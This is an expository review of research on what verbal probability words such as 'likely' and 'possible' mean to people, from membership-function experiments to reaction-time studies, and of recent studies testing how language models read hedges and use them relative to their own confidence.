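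The argument for "around" applies only partly to words like "likely". The number of guests can take many values, and every detail of the listener's distribution over it can matter. A single drug interaction either happens or doesn't, so a decision about one patient depends only on the mean of the listener's distribution over the chance. "Around 70 per cent" and "between 55 and 85 per cent" may produce differently shaped distributions, but if both have a mean of 0.7, they lead to the same decision. The extra information in a vague hedge is useful when the listener will see further cases or is responsible for many patients at once, provided that people interpret the word as making some chances more probable than others.

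## Measurements of what probability words mean to people

The trapezoid for "likely" uses invented degrees of membership. Psychologists have tried to measure real ones since the 1970s. Asking people for a number is the obvious method but also the most suspect, because someone who reports that "likely" fits a probability of 0.55 to degree one third may have made up the figure to be helpful. In 1986, Wallsten and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead.

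The researchers ran two experiments, each with the same two tasks. Participants saw probabilities as spinners, discs with a coloured sector whose size showed the chance of landing on it, so they did not have to judge numerals. In the first task, they judged which of two spinners a word described better, and by how much. In the second, they judged which of two words described a spinner better, and by how much. The researchers built each person's membership functions from the first task alone and used the second as a check.

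### From comparisons to a curve

Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, used the same procedure and set out the arithmetic. The participant moves an arrow along a line towards the better-described spinner, and moves it further the bigger the difference. Let $R(i,j)$ be the arrow's position, from 1 when spinner $i$ is far better described to 0 when spinner $j$ is. The difference score is

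$$D(i,j) = 2R(i,j) - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the word describes both equally well. A spinner's scale value is the average of its difference scores against all the spinners, including a 0 against itself.

A hypothetical participant compares spinners with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in pairs, placing an arrow on a scale to show how much better "likely" describes one than the other. The participant places the arrow at 0.9 for the 0.7 spinner over the 0.5 spinner, at 0.7 for the 0.9 spinner over the 0.5 spinner, and at 0.3 for the 0.9 spinner over the 0.7 spinner.

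| Spinner | Against 0.5 | Against 0.7 | Against 0.9 | Average | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

This participant is perfectly consistent, since the gaps between the averages reproduce every comparison. Real participants are not perfectly consistent, and the averages mean little if their comparisons contradict one another. In measurement theory, judgements must therefore satisfy certain axioms before they can be represented as differences on a scale. For example, larger margins must add up to a larger total. Suppose "likely" describes 0.7 better than 0.6 by a wider margin than it describes 0.8 better than 0.9, and describes 0.6 better than 0.5 by a wider margin than 0.9 better than 0.95. Then its margin for 0.7 over 0.5 must also exceed its margin for 0.8 over 0.95. People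 who answered carelessly would often break this rule.

Wallsten and colleagues found that their participants satisfied the axioms well and that the scales fitted the judgements closely. The functions also predicted people's answers in the second task, which was to compare two words. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) acknowledge in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that the two tasks are very alike, so this is a fairly mild test. But it does show that the curves do more than summarise the answers used to fit them.

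The method fixes the scale only up to a linear transformation, so researchers can add a constant to every value or multiply every value by a positive number without contradicting any answer. The 0 in the table comes from this rescaling; the participant never said that "likely" doesn't fit 0.5 at all. Degrees of 0.2, 1 and 0.6 would match the comparisons just as well as 0, 1 and 0.5.

The missing zero affects both conversions described earlier. Walley's probability interval depends on the area under the curve, which grows if the whole curve is raised. Bayes' rule depends on the ratios between degrees. If a listener starts with equal priors on the three probabilities and treats each degree as the chance that a speaker would use the hedge at that probability, the resulting mean is 0.77 with the first set of degrees and 0.74 with the second. A researcher could also multiply the curve by a constant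 to make its area 1, and it would still fit the comparisons. The comparisons therefore cannot show that a hedge has a membership function rather than a confidence distribution.

People may judge ratios rather than the differences assumed so far. In that case the researcher takes geometric means of $R/(1-R)$, and the same three comparisons give degrees of about 0.13, 1 and 0.36. The axioms can't separate the two models, since taking logarithms turns any set of ratios into a set of differences. The 1986 data fitted both about equally well. Rapoport and colleagues spaced their spinners further apart, which made the models' predictions differ more, and found that the difference model fitted better.

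### The shapes people produce

Rapoport and colleagues tested 20 graduate students at the University of North Carolina, all native English speakers. After a practice session, each student judged five phrases in two further sessions, generally a day or two apart, with six spinners per phrase. Under the difference model, the arrow positions correlated with those the scale predicted at an average of 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the phrase and session. The fit was worst for "possible". Each person's scale values from the two sessions correlated at 0.86 on average.

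After only a day or two, people may remember what they answered. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?* (Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) develops a Bayesian framework for testing stability and applies it to quantifiers, words such as "most" and "few".

About 90 per cent of the curves had a sensible shape: they rose steadily, fell steadily or had a single peak, allowing for a small wobble. Among the curves that steadily rose or fell, 44 of the 46 for high phrases such as "probable" rose, and all 42 for low phrases such as "improbable" fell.

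The shapes of these curves help show whether "likely" still fits a near-certain event, and so whether the trapezoid should have a falling side. Of the 40 curves for "probable" and "likely", 20 had a single peak, 17 rose throughout, two fell and one was irregular. In about half the curves, then, the word fit the top of the range less well than some lower probability. The true share may be higher, because the top spinner showed 0.95, and Wallsten and Budescu suspect that many of the steadily rising curves would have turned down if the experimenters had included probabilities closer to 1.

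Half of the 20 pair-comparison curves for the plain words rose to a single peak and then fell, but only two of the 20 for phrases with "very" did. Zadeh's rule for "very", which squares each degree of membership, cannot produce that change because it leaves the peak where it was. In ten cases the plain word's curve already rose or fell steadily. Seven of these agreed well with Zadeh's general model, which raises the degrees to some power above 1, and none agreed with a rival model that slides the whole curve along the scale. "Rather" had no consistent effect. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that it weakens a phrase for some people and strengthens it for others.

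The students also rated directly how well each phrase described each spinner, by moving an arrow between "not at all" and "very well". This took six judgements per phrase instead of 15 and gave curves of much the same shape. But the directly rated curves were higher in 52 of 100 cases and lower in only 11. Higher curves make a word look vaguer, so the measured vagueness depends partly on how the question is asked. When the students ranked the spinners, the order agreed slightly better with the comparisons than with the ratings (average correlations of 0.88 and 0.82), which is some reason to trust the comparisons more. Comparing the heights of the curves assumes that both methods share a zero and a unit, and Rapoport and colleagues concede that nobody can test this.

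Before measuring membership functions, Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability each word could stand for. Wallsten and Budescu report that the median width of a person's range varied from about 0.1 for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" to over 0.5 for "possible". They cite a later study of 65 people and 19 phrases, in which the median width was zero only for "absolutely impossible", "tossup" and "absolutely certain".

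Such wide ranges are evidence against the idea that each person attaches one number to a word. How well a word fits a probability usually changes gradually within the range, which a plain interval cannot represent. Only a small minority of the measured functions had the narrow, flat-topped shape of a precise term, and most of these were for phrases like "tossup" and "even odds".

### Reaction times and bets

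A membership curve is of little interest unless it predicts more than further answers about spinners. *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty* (Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten, 1989) reports how long people took to pick the higher or lower of two expressions, such as "likely" and "sixty-five per cent". The numbers were spelled out so that reading speed would not favour them.

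In the first experiment, 20 people compared seven words and seven numbers in all 91 pairings. They compared 0.89 number pairs per second, 0.64 word pairs and 0.62 mixed pairs. They contradicted themselves on 1.7 per cent of the number pairs, 9.3 per cent of the word pairs and 12.4 per cent of the mixed pairs. For all three kinds of pair, people decided faster when the two expressions were further apart. The same pattern appears when people compare digits or animal sizes, and it suggests that people place words and numbers on one mental scale.

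An existing model predicts response times in such comparisons using only each item's distance from the end of the scale named in the question. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues added a fixed delay whenever a pair contained a word, on the theory that people must first settle on a value for it. This raised the median share of the variation in response times that the model explained from 16 to 31 per cent, which is still modest. The revised model assumed that the expressions were evenly spaced, but the low words were close together.

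For the second experiment they measured 12 new participants' membership functions and derived two quantities from them. The first is a word's location, the average probability weighted by degree of membership:

$$L_w = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu_w(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu_w(p)\,dp}.$$

The second is the overlap between two expressions $x$ and $y$, the highest degree to which any single probability fits both:

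$$O_{xy} = \max_p \min\{\mu_x(p), \mu_y(p)\}.$$

The invented trapezoid for "likely" has a location of 0.725. If we treat a number as perfectly precise, its overlap with a word is the word's degree at that number, so "likely" overlaps with "fifty-five per cent" to degree one third and with "seventy per cent" to degree 1. People should therefore take longer to say whether "likely" is higher or lower than 70 per cent than to compare it with 55 per cent. Location predicts the same thing, since 0.70 is nearer to 0.725 than 0.55 is. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues recognise that overlap and closeness in location usually go together, and that response times can't fully separate their effects.

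The model with location and overlap fitted individual participants' data well. Wallsten and Budescu state that it predicted the response times 70 per cent better than the version without membership functions. They also report an experiment with money at stake, in which forecasters described chance events in words or numbers and other people bid for lotteries on those events. The bids generally agreed with the bidders' own membership functions for the forecasters' phrases.

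Probability phrases also have a slant, which spinners seem to leave out. "There is a small chance" directs attention to reasons why the event might happen, and "it is doubtful" to reasons why it might not, even when a speaker has the same low probability in mind. Researchers asked participants to rate phrases against probabilities from 0 to 1 and then complete sentences containing them, which revealed the slant. The shape of a phrase's membership function was strongly associated with its slant, so the function may already capture some of what looks like tone.

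### One person's vagueness and disagreement between people

Rapoport and colleagues call it meaningless to average the curves of different people. To see why, suppose one listener accepts "likely" for any probability from 0.55 up, a second from 0.60 and a third from 0.65, and each is certain of their cutoff. One listener accepts the word at 0.55, two at 0.60 and all three at 0.65, so the averages are one third, two thirds and 1. These are the same values as on the rising side of the trapezoid, although the word is not vague to any of the listeners.

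Three listeners who each feel that "likely" fits 0.60 to degree two thirds would produce the same average at 0.60 as the first group, in which each person draws a line between what counts as "likely" and what doesn't. A doctor who got to know the first group could learn where each person's line is and avoid all misunderstanding near it, but this wouldn't work with the second group because its members have no such line. The researcher can tell the groups apart only by keeping the individual answers.

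Averaging people's curves can also create a shape that no individual's curve has. Suppose one person's curve for "possible" rises, with membership degrees of 0, 0.4 and 1 at probabilities of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.77, and another's falls, with degrees of 1, 0.4 and 0. The averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so a pooled chart would have two peaks, as if everyone gave the word two meanings. Real curves for "possible" do differ in this way. Of the 40 that Rapoport and colleagues collected, 22 had a single peak, six rose, three fell and nine were irregular. When Jaffe-Katz and colleagues ranked their 14 words and numbers by each person's judgements, "possible" was in 11 different positions.

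The meaning of a probability word varies both within one person's use and between people, but studies differ on which variation is larger. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people translated words into single numbers. Individuals were fairly consistent with themselves but differed a lot from one another. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly described 11 spinner probabilities in their own words, using 111 different phrases between them. In about half the cases, the use of a phrase varied more within one person than between people. The results probably differ because the tasks were different. Someone who thinks "likely" covers everything from 0.6 to 0.9 can still give 0.75 as its best single value every time, so their answers don't show the range.

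Groups can have the same median for a probability expression however much their members disagree. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), doctors, medical students and other professionals gave percentages for 12 expressions, and the medians of the three groups were almost the same. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) asked for the best single number for each of 18 expressions, the range of numbers that fitted each expression, and the expressions that fitted each number. The three methods gave very similar results, and phrases built on "probable" matched those built on "likely". Results like these justify a table of typical values for a population, but a doctor can't use them to tell what a particular patient will understand.

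One short procedure is designed to describe the group. It asks each person for three numbers per word: the most typical value, the lowest and the highest. In a German study, 85 students did this for 11 frequency words such as "sometimes" and "often", and the researchers fitted one membership function per word. They based each function's width on the average of people's own limits, which reflects vagueness, and its steepness on how the answers were distributed across the sample, which also reflects disagreement. A group curve is a sensible choice for designing a questionnaire, where the same words must work for everybody, but it doesn't show how vague "often" is to any one student.

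It is therefore too strong to call averages "meaningless". When a speaker knows nothing about the listener, the pooled curve is a reasonable guide to how a random member of the audience would take a word. But its slopes don't measure how vague the word is to one person.

### From ratings to actual use

If people disagree because they have different vocabularies, one could try to translate between them. Twenty-nine University of Maryland students each chose seven probability phrases they would normally use and ranked them from lowest to highest. Together they chose 102 different phrases, 64 of which appeared on only one person's list. Each student then picked one of their seven phrases to describe each of 100 spinners, whose probabilities were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and each of 100 possible future events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. They also gave numerical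 probabilities for the events.

These choices show which probabilities a person uses a phrase for. The researchers treated two people's phrases as equivalent to the extent that the two distributions of probabilities matched. The best predictor of a match was each phrase's rank, from lowest to highest probability, among its user's phrases. Differences in rank had an average correlation of 0.64 with differences in use, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for two measures based on membership functions. A translator could therefore replace the speaker's third-lowest phrase with the listener's third-lowest phrase without measuring membership functions. It would still need both people's rankings, and the experiment made this easy by giving everyone exactly seven phrases.

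The same students rated how well percentages from 0 to 100 could substitute for their phrases. For 24 of the 29 students, the peaks of these rated curves fell in the same order as the typical probabilities from actual use, for both spinners and events. The distributions from actual use overlapped heavily even without a slider, so graded meanings are not just a product of rating scales. The curves and the distributions were both somewhat broader for future events than for spinners, so curves measured with spinners probably understate how vague hedges are in ordinary conversation, where people seldom know the odds exactly.

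Ratings and use still measure different things, because each student had to pick exactly one phrase per spinner even when several fitted equally well. Graded judgements also don't show that fuzzy set theory is the right account of hedges. The sharp but variable meanings discussed earlier could produce them too, if a person's cut-off for "likely" moves from one occasion to the next. The measurement axioms don't exclude this, since people could be as consistent in comparing how readily they would use a word as in comparing how well it fits.

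Kipper and Jameson (1994), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, measured membership functions for 12 German adverb phrases and 17 forms of modal verbs, such as "can" and "should". Two groups of 24 students imagined a player in a game of chance who has to say whether a spin has won before seeing where the wheel stopped. They rated how realistic each phrase would be as the player's answer. Most expressions fell into three classes: those for high probabilities, those for low probabilities, and those that fitted a wide middle range about equally well.

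Kipper and Jameson stored the average curves in PRACMA, a program that could play the buyer or the seller of a used car. People's individual curves differed considerably, but the two had found the averages typical in shape. In one example, the seller thinks the car has a 25 per cent chance of passing its next inspection and says that it "could pass". The program, as buyer, starts with a prior distribution over the car's chances of passing and updates it by Bayes' rule. To do this, it treats the degrees on the stored curve for "could pass" as the relative chances that a seller would make that remark at each probability. It can then revise this estimate to account for what the seller wants the buyer to believe and which other remarks the seller chose not to make.

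Kipper and Jameson say that they are assuming degrees can be converted to chances. The ratings can't confirm this because the students judged whether an answer was realistic, not how often a player would give it.

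## Tests of how language models read and use hedges

Kipper and Jameson's program got its membership functions from students. A large language model learns hedges from text, without being given a membership function for any of them, so researchers have to test how it interprets them. Some ask a model what probability "likely" stands for, which tests how it reads the word. Others have it answer questions and measure its confidence in each answer that contains "likely", which tests how it uses the word. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it gave a reasonable probability for "likely" but used the word in every answer, regardless of its confidence.

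### Asking models for a number

In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues published a test of how 19 models read expressions of probability. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model was given 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", one at a time, and replied with a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the event would happen. The prompt defined 0 as never, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as always, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered every prompt ten times. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

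On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, and they matched people almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The gap was widest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The models also disagreed with one another most about this word. The human figure is a poor guide because respondents in the older studies split between readings near 0 and readings near 50, so very few of them may have meant anything close to 37.

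Except at the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models rated each word about 5 points higher on average. For "probable" and "improbable" the sums are 84 and 91. The shift may be larger for negative words, but the difference was only about 2 points and of borderline statistical significance, and Petridis and colleagues call it no more than suggestive.

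They warn that a patient who hears that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a lower chance than the model is expressing. This follows only if a word stands for the same chance when the model writes it as when the model reads it. A second experiment tested part of that assumption. Each model received a number, such as 73, and gave a word or short phrase for it. In a separate query, it received its own phrase and gave a number back. Each model did this 150 times.

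On average, GPT-5.5's final number differed from the starting number by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. A program that ignored the input and always answered 50 would miss by 25 on average. GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did worse than that. The researchers could not distinguish Mistral-7B's results from a random pairing of inputs and outputs.

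Even a perfectly consistent model will show some error, because it has to use each phrase for many numbers. Petridis and colleagues estimate the minimum error as $25/k$, where $k$ is the number of different values the model gave back, and attribute any error above it to inconsistency. That is too strict, since the formula assumes that the values are evenly spaced. For example, a model might use "impossible" for everything below 50 and "certain" for everything above, and convert the two words back to 0 and 100. It follows one rule in both directions, but its average error is 25, twice the estimated minimum of 12.5.

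Two studies from 2024 had already found some of these patterns in older models. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Most of the models followed the human pattern, but their answers bunched much more tightly around a few values than people's did.

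This bunching raises a model's score on the study's main measure, which is the chance that an answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. Suppose 40 per cent of people answer 70 for "likely", 30 per cent answer 60 and 30 per cent answer 80. A model that always answers 70 matches a random person 40 per cent of the time, while two random people match each other only 34 per cent of the time. In the study, GPT-4 scored 24.4 and individual people scored 17.6. A model that reproduced the full spread of human answers would also have scored about 17.6, so GPT-4's higher score is not evidence that it better captured how people's readings vary.

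Belem and colleagues also found that what the models had learned about a statement affected their answers. The researchers repeated the test with statements that anyone can check, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima, and with false versions of them. The models were still asked what the speaker believed, but the six best gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. Some shift is reasonable because, by Bayes' rule, a listener who expects speakers to know their capitals should infer slightly more confidence from "likely" when the statement is true. But the people in the study had the same reason to shift and shifted much less.

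Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models gave for 17 hedges with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the hedges and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from people's, but there was no difference for "almost certain" and "about even". Switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for "highly likely" by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. In some versions of the test, a model gave the same number every time for a word.

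Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose hedges. In one question, it saw the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of them below 99, and had to choose "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" to describe whether the next one would be below 99. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent, and it often used the same phrase even as the true probability rose.

### Why repeated numbers do not measure a membership function

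When a prompt asks for the single best number for "likely", a model's answers don't show the range of probabilities that the word fits, and the same is true of people's answers. A bar chart of ten such answers, with a tall bar at 70 and short ones at 65 and 75, is therefore not the model's membership function.

With a model, the width of the chart also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model gives answers other than its most probable one. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 it answers 70 with a chance of 80 per cent, and 65 and 75 with 10 per cent each. The share of 70s rises to 97 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, falls to 59 per cent at 2, and reaches 100 per cent at 0, although the word is equally vague in every case. Petridis and colleagues used each provider's default temperature, and those defaults differ.

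Some of the spread comes from confusion. When asked for a reason along with the number, most models gave more uniform answers, but GPT-5.4 nano's answers for "impossible" scattered. Some were near 0, others were 50 for lack of context, and one was 90 because the model had reversed the scale. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a 1 after estimating how likely anyone was to type such an oddly punctuated prompt. These answers don't measure how well "impossible" fits a probability of 0.5. Several of the larger models also gave more varied answers for "possible" when asked for a reason. That variety may reflect two real senses of the word, as it seems to in people, but ten answers per model are too few to show two separate peaks.

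Pooling the 19 models wouldn't help either, because the chart would mix disagreement with vagueness, as pooled charts of people do.

The method that Wallsten and colleagues used on people would suit language models well. A researcher could show the model the sentence "It is likely that the next ball will be red" and two bags of 100 balls, one with 55 red balls and the other with 70, then ask which bag the sentence describes better, and by how much on a scale from 0 to 100. Eleven proportions make 55 pairs per hedge, or 110 prompts if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. Varying the story, with spinners or groups of patients in place of bags, would be better than repeating one prompt, because differences among repeated answers mostly reflect the sampling temperature. The researcher would then check the answers against the measurement axioms and a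 second task, as in the original experiments, and ask directly which bags the hedge doesn't fit at all, because comparisons don't show where membership is zero.

Such a test could distinguish a graded meaning from a stored number. A model that had attached 70 to "likely" would compare bags by their distance from 70. It would favor 70 red balls over 75 by the same margin as 75 over 80, and its curves for all hedges would have the same tent shape, peaking at different numbers. A model whose meaning for "likely" resembled the trapezoid would treat 70 and 75 as equally good fits, and it would give "possible" a wider curve than "even chance".

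Petridis, Belem, Tang and their respective colleagues don't report a test of this kind, and neither do the three studies described below of how models use hedges. The closest is a 2023 study by Sileo and Moens, cited by Belem and colleagues, which examined whether models can tell two hedges apart and rank them. Ranking hedges doesn't show how well any of them fits a given probability.

### How sure models are when they hedge

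In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied how models use hedges. They allow that a model may give hedges its own meanings. If it says "perhaps" only when it is very sure, anyone who knows this can still infer its confidence from the word. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets, ranging from school science to obscure facts about films and authors.

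To measure how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question 20 more times, while another model judged whether each new answer agreed with the sentence. An answer that neither agrees nor disagrees counts as half a contradiction. If 14 answers agree, four contradict the sentence and two do neither, the internal confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20 = 0.75. For each hedge and each dataset, they then averaged the internal confidence of all the sentences that contained the hedge. These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model:

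| Hedge | Hard facts (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Sentence logic (WNLI) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

This model's average internal confidence was higher for "possibly" on school science questions than for "probably" on difficult factual questions. Liu and Cohan tested how well such averages carry over to new questions. They took the average for a hedge from one set of questions and compared it with the internal confidence of each new sentence containing that hedge. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, for new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for questions from a different dataset.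 Larger models generally had smaller errors. In the Qwen3 family, the error across datasets fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest.

Some of this error comes from the measurement itself. If a model has a steady 70 per cent chance of agreeing with its own sentence, the share of agreement in a sample of 20 answers will miss 0.7 by 0.08 on average. The prompt may also have distorted the results, because it told the models to hedge their answers and to give only the hedged answer. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1. The software that picked out hedges also produced some odd results. It counted "often" as a hedge in a GPT-5 sentence about colder oceans often being more hostile to algae, though the word there describes the oceans rather than the model's confidence.

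Most models ranked hedges less consistently across datasets than they first appeared to. Liu and Cohan ordered each model's hedges by average internal confidence on every dataset and correlated the orders, with a value of 1 meaning that two datasets give the same order. Of the 13 models, 11 scored 0.68 or more, but the rankings included sentences without any hedge as an extra category. When Liu and Cohan removed these sentences, rank agreement fell for 11 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini-3-Flash. It stayed level for one small Qwen model and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama3.3-70B.

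A single item that two datasets rank the same way can greatly raise their rank correlation. If the datasets rank three hedges in opposite orders, the correlation is −1, but adding unhedged sentences at the top of both lists raises it to +0.2. Most of the models reliably separated hedging from not hedging, but they were much less reliable at separating one hedge from another.

### A fixed rule can produce shifting averages

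The shifting averages alone don't establish Liu and Cohan's conclusion that models fail to apply their own dictionaries consistently. Suppose a model follows one fixed rule and says "likely" whenever its internal confidence is either 0.6 or 0.9. On an easy dataset, 80 per cent of its uses are at 0.9, so the average confidence behind "likely" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. On a hard dataset, 80 per cent are at 0.6, and the average is 0.66. The average depends on how common each level of confidence is as well as on the rule, just as a listener's estimate under Bayes' rule depends on the prior.

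The same imaginary model also produces errors of the size that Liu and Cohan found. On the easy dataset, 80 per cent of its uses lie 0.06 from the average and 20 per cent lie 0.24 from it, so the average error is about 0.10. The average error on the hard dataset is the same. If a researcher applies one dataset's average to the other, the error doubles to about 0.20. Researchers therefore can't tell a fixed rule from an unstable one by looking at the errors within and across datasets, or at how much a hedge's average varies between datasets.

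Another of their results fits a fixed rule. For seven of the 13 models, the average confidence behind a hedge correlates with the model's accuracy on the dataset at more than 0.6. Easier questions would raise the averages even if the rule never changed. But a rule that changed with the difficulty of the questions could produce the same correlation, so this result doesn't show whether the rule is fixed.

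For "likely", Qwen3-32B has an average of 0.57 (standard deviation 0.16) on hard facts and 0.96 (standard deviation 0.10) on school science. A single rule could produce both results only if it allowed the word for any value from roughly 0.4 to 1. Such a rule is possible, but the word would then convey very little by itself.

Liu and Cohan also note that different hedges have similar averages within a dataset, as the four do in the SelfAware column. They take this as a sign that models barely distinguish hedges, and add that internal confidence on each task generally ranges from 0 to 1. But a wide range doesn't show where most of the answers lie. If nearly all of them have a confidence around 0.9, every hedge will average near 0.9, even if the model uses hedges sensibly.

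The rankings are the best evidence against a fixed rule. If "probably" becomes steadily more common relative to "might" as a model's confidence rises, then the model's average confidence when it uses "probably" can't be lower than when it uses "might", whatever the mix of questions. The hedges of a model with a fixed and well-ordered vocabulary should therefore keep the same order on every dataset, apart from chance. Qwen3-32B's ranking is not entirely consistent, since "might" comes out above "probably" on hard facts and far below it on sentence logic.

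Chance could explain part of that. The first gap is only 0.03. Qwen3-32B used each hedge about 300 times per dataset on average. With that many uses, a gap of that size would be somewhat unusual by chance in a single pair, but not in one of dozens of pairs. Liu and Cohan checked whether rare hedges were distorting their results by raising the minimum number of uses from 10 to 100, and rank agreement hardly changed. But those rankings still included the unhedged sentences. Nobody has shown that the much lower figures without those sentences would also stay about the same under this check.

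A direct test would take all the sentences with an internal confidence of about 0.9 and count what share of them contain "likely" on each dataset. Under a fixed rule, the shares should be roughly equal whether the questions are easy or hard. Liu and Cohan have the data for this, since they needed the confidence of every sentence to compute their averages, but their figures only show the confidence for each hedge. The distinction matters less to users, because someone who learned from school science questions that Qwen3-32B's "likely" means 0.96 would trust it far too much on hard factual questions under either explanation.

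### Values fitted to right answers and to listeners

Duan and colleagues fit a value to each hedge from the model's record of right and wrong answers, without considering how sure the model is. Their paper takes its title from a result for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The fitted value for "very likely" is 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "likely" is 0.000, compared with 0.655. If these values were probabilities, 0.000 would mean that GPT-4o is never right when it says "likely" on SciQ, although even random guessing would sometimes be right.

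Duan and colleagues do not state how many answers these values are based on. They trained on 300 questions per dataset, and the full list for GPT-4o on SciQ contains 23 phrases. If every answer contained one phrase and the phrases were equally common, each phrase would have about 13 answers, and the rarer ones must have had fewer. The large numbers in the paper's table of human values, such as 2,227 for "likely", are counts of ratings by people.

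The values look odd. "Very likely" shares its 0.355 with seven other phrases, including "because" and "closely tied", which aren't hedges. Every value on the list is a multiple of 1/31 to the precision given. Rescaling rounded scores to run from 0 to 1 would produce this pattern, and 0.000 would then mean only that "likely" scored lowest. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on medical questions, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" a value of 0.008, and neither can reflect how the model uses the phrase. The values are therefore very weak evidence that "very likely" signals uncertainty in GPT-4o.

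The fitted values are still useful for sorting answers. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4o on school mathematics, the table of human values gave 0.41 and the fitted values about 0.6. In another check, increasing the training set from 100 to 500 answers raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60, so the method still needed more data. Because the method defines a hedge by how often the model is right when using it, an overconfident model's "almost certain" would get a lower value. That helps a program that looks up the hedge in the fitted table, but a person who reads the hedge in its ordinary sense is still misled.

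Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, show how well a point estimate can capture listeners' readings of hedges. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 sentences, and collected five listener ratings from 0 to 100 for each. They then trained a small language model to predict the average rating from the whole sentence, so that it could handle phrasings missing from tables of hedges. Its root-mean-square error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a rating. The small model also runs in seconds on an ordinary computer.

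The 7 points are the distance to an average of filtered ratings. Tao and colleagues dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level of confidence, and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 they had collected. The final test used 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings. Many of the dropped ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter can also remove the rating of someone who honestly hears "I believe" as 30 when others hear 70. They admit that both readings are reasonable and that a distribution might represent hedges more faithfully than an average.

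The average is good enough for finding gross overconfidence. On the hard facts of SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 had an expected calibration error of 0.54 when it just answered the questions, and 0.20 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5 hardly changed, with an error of 0.47 in both cases. Differences as large as Claude's would remain under any plausible choice of values for the hedges, but a difference of a few hundredths might not, as the earlier example with 100 drug questions showed.

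### Training hedges to match internal agreement

Claude's improvement shows that a model can have some information about its own reliability that its answers leave out unless someone asks for it. But instructions don't always help. Liu and Cohan tried a prompt that told four models they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. In earlier work, this kind of prompt had brought models' hedges closer to what people would expect. In Liu and Cohan's test, it moved the average confidences of different hedges even closer together, so the words distinguished high from low confidence less well.

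Training can tie a model's hedges more directly to its confidence. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 200 questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the model, computed how much the answers differed in meaning, and assigned the question to one of five levels, from "high" to "completely uncertain". Stronger models had written sentences for each level, and Qwen3-8B learned to respond to each question with sentences from the level that matched how much its own answers had differed.

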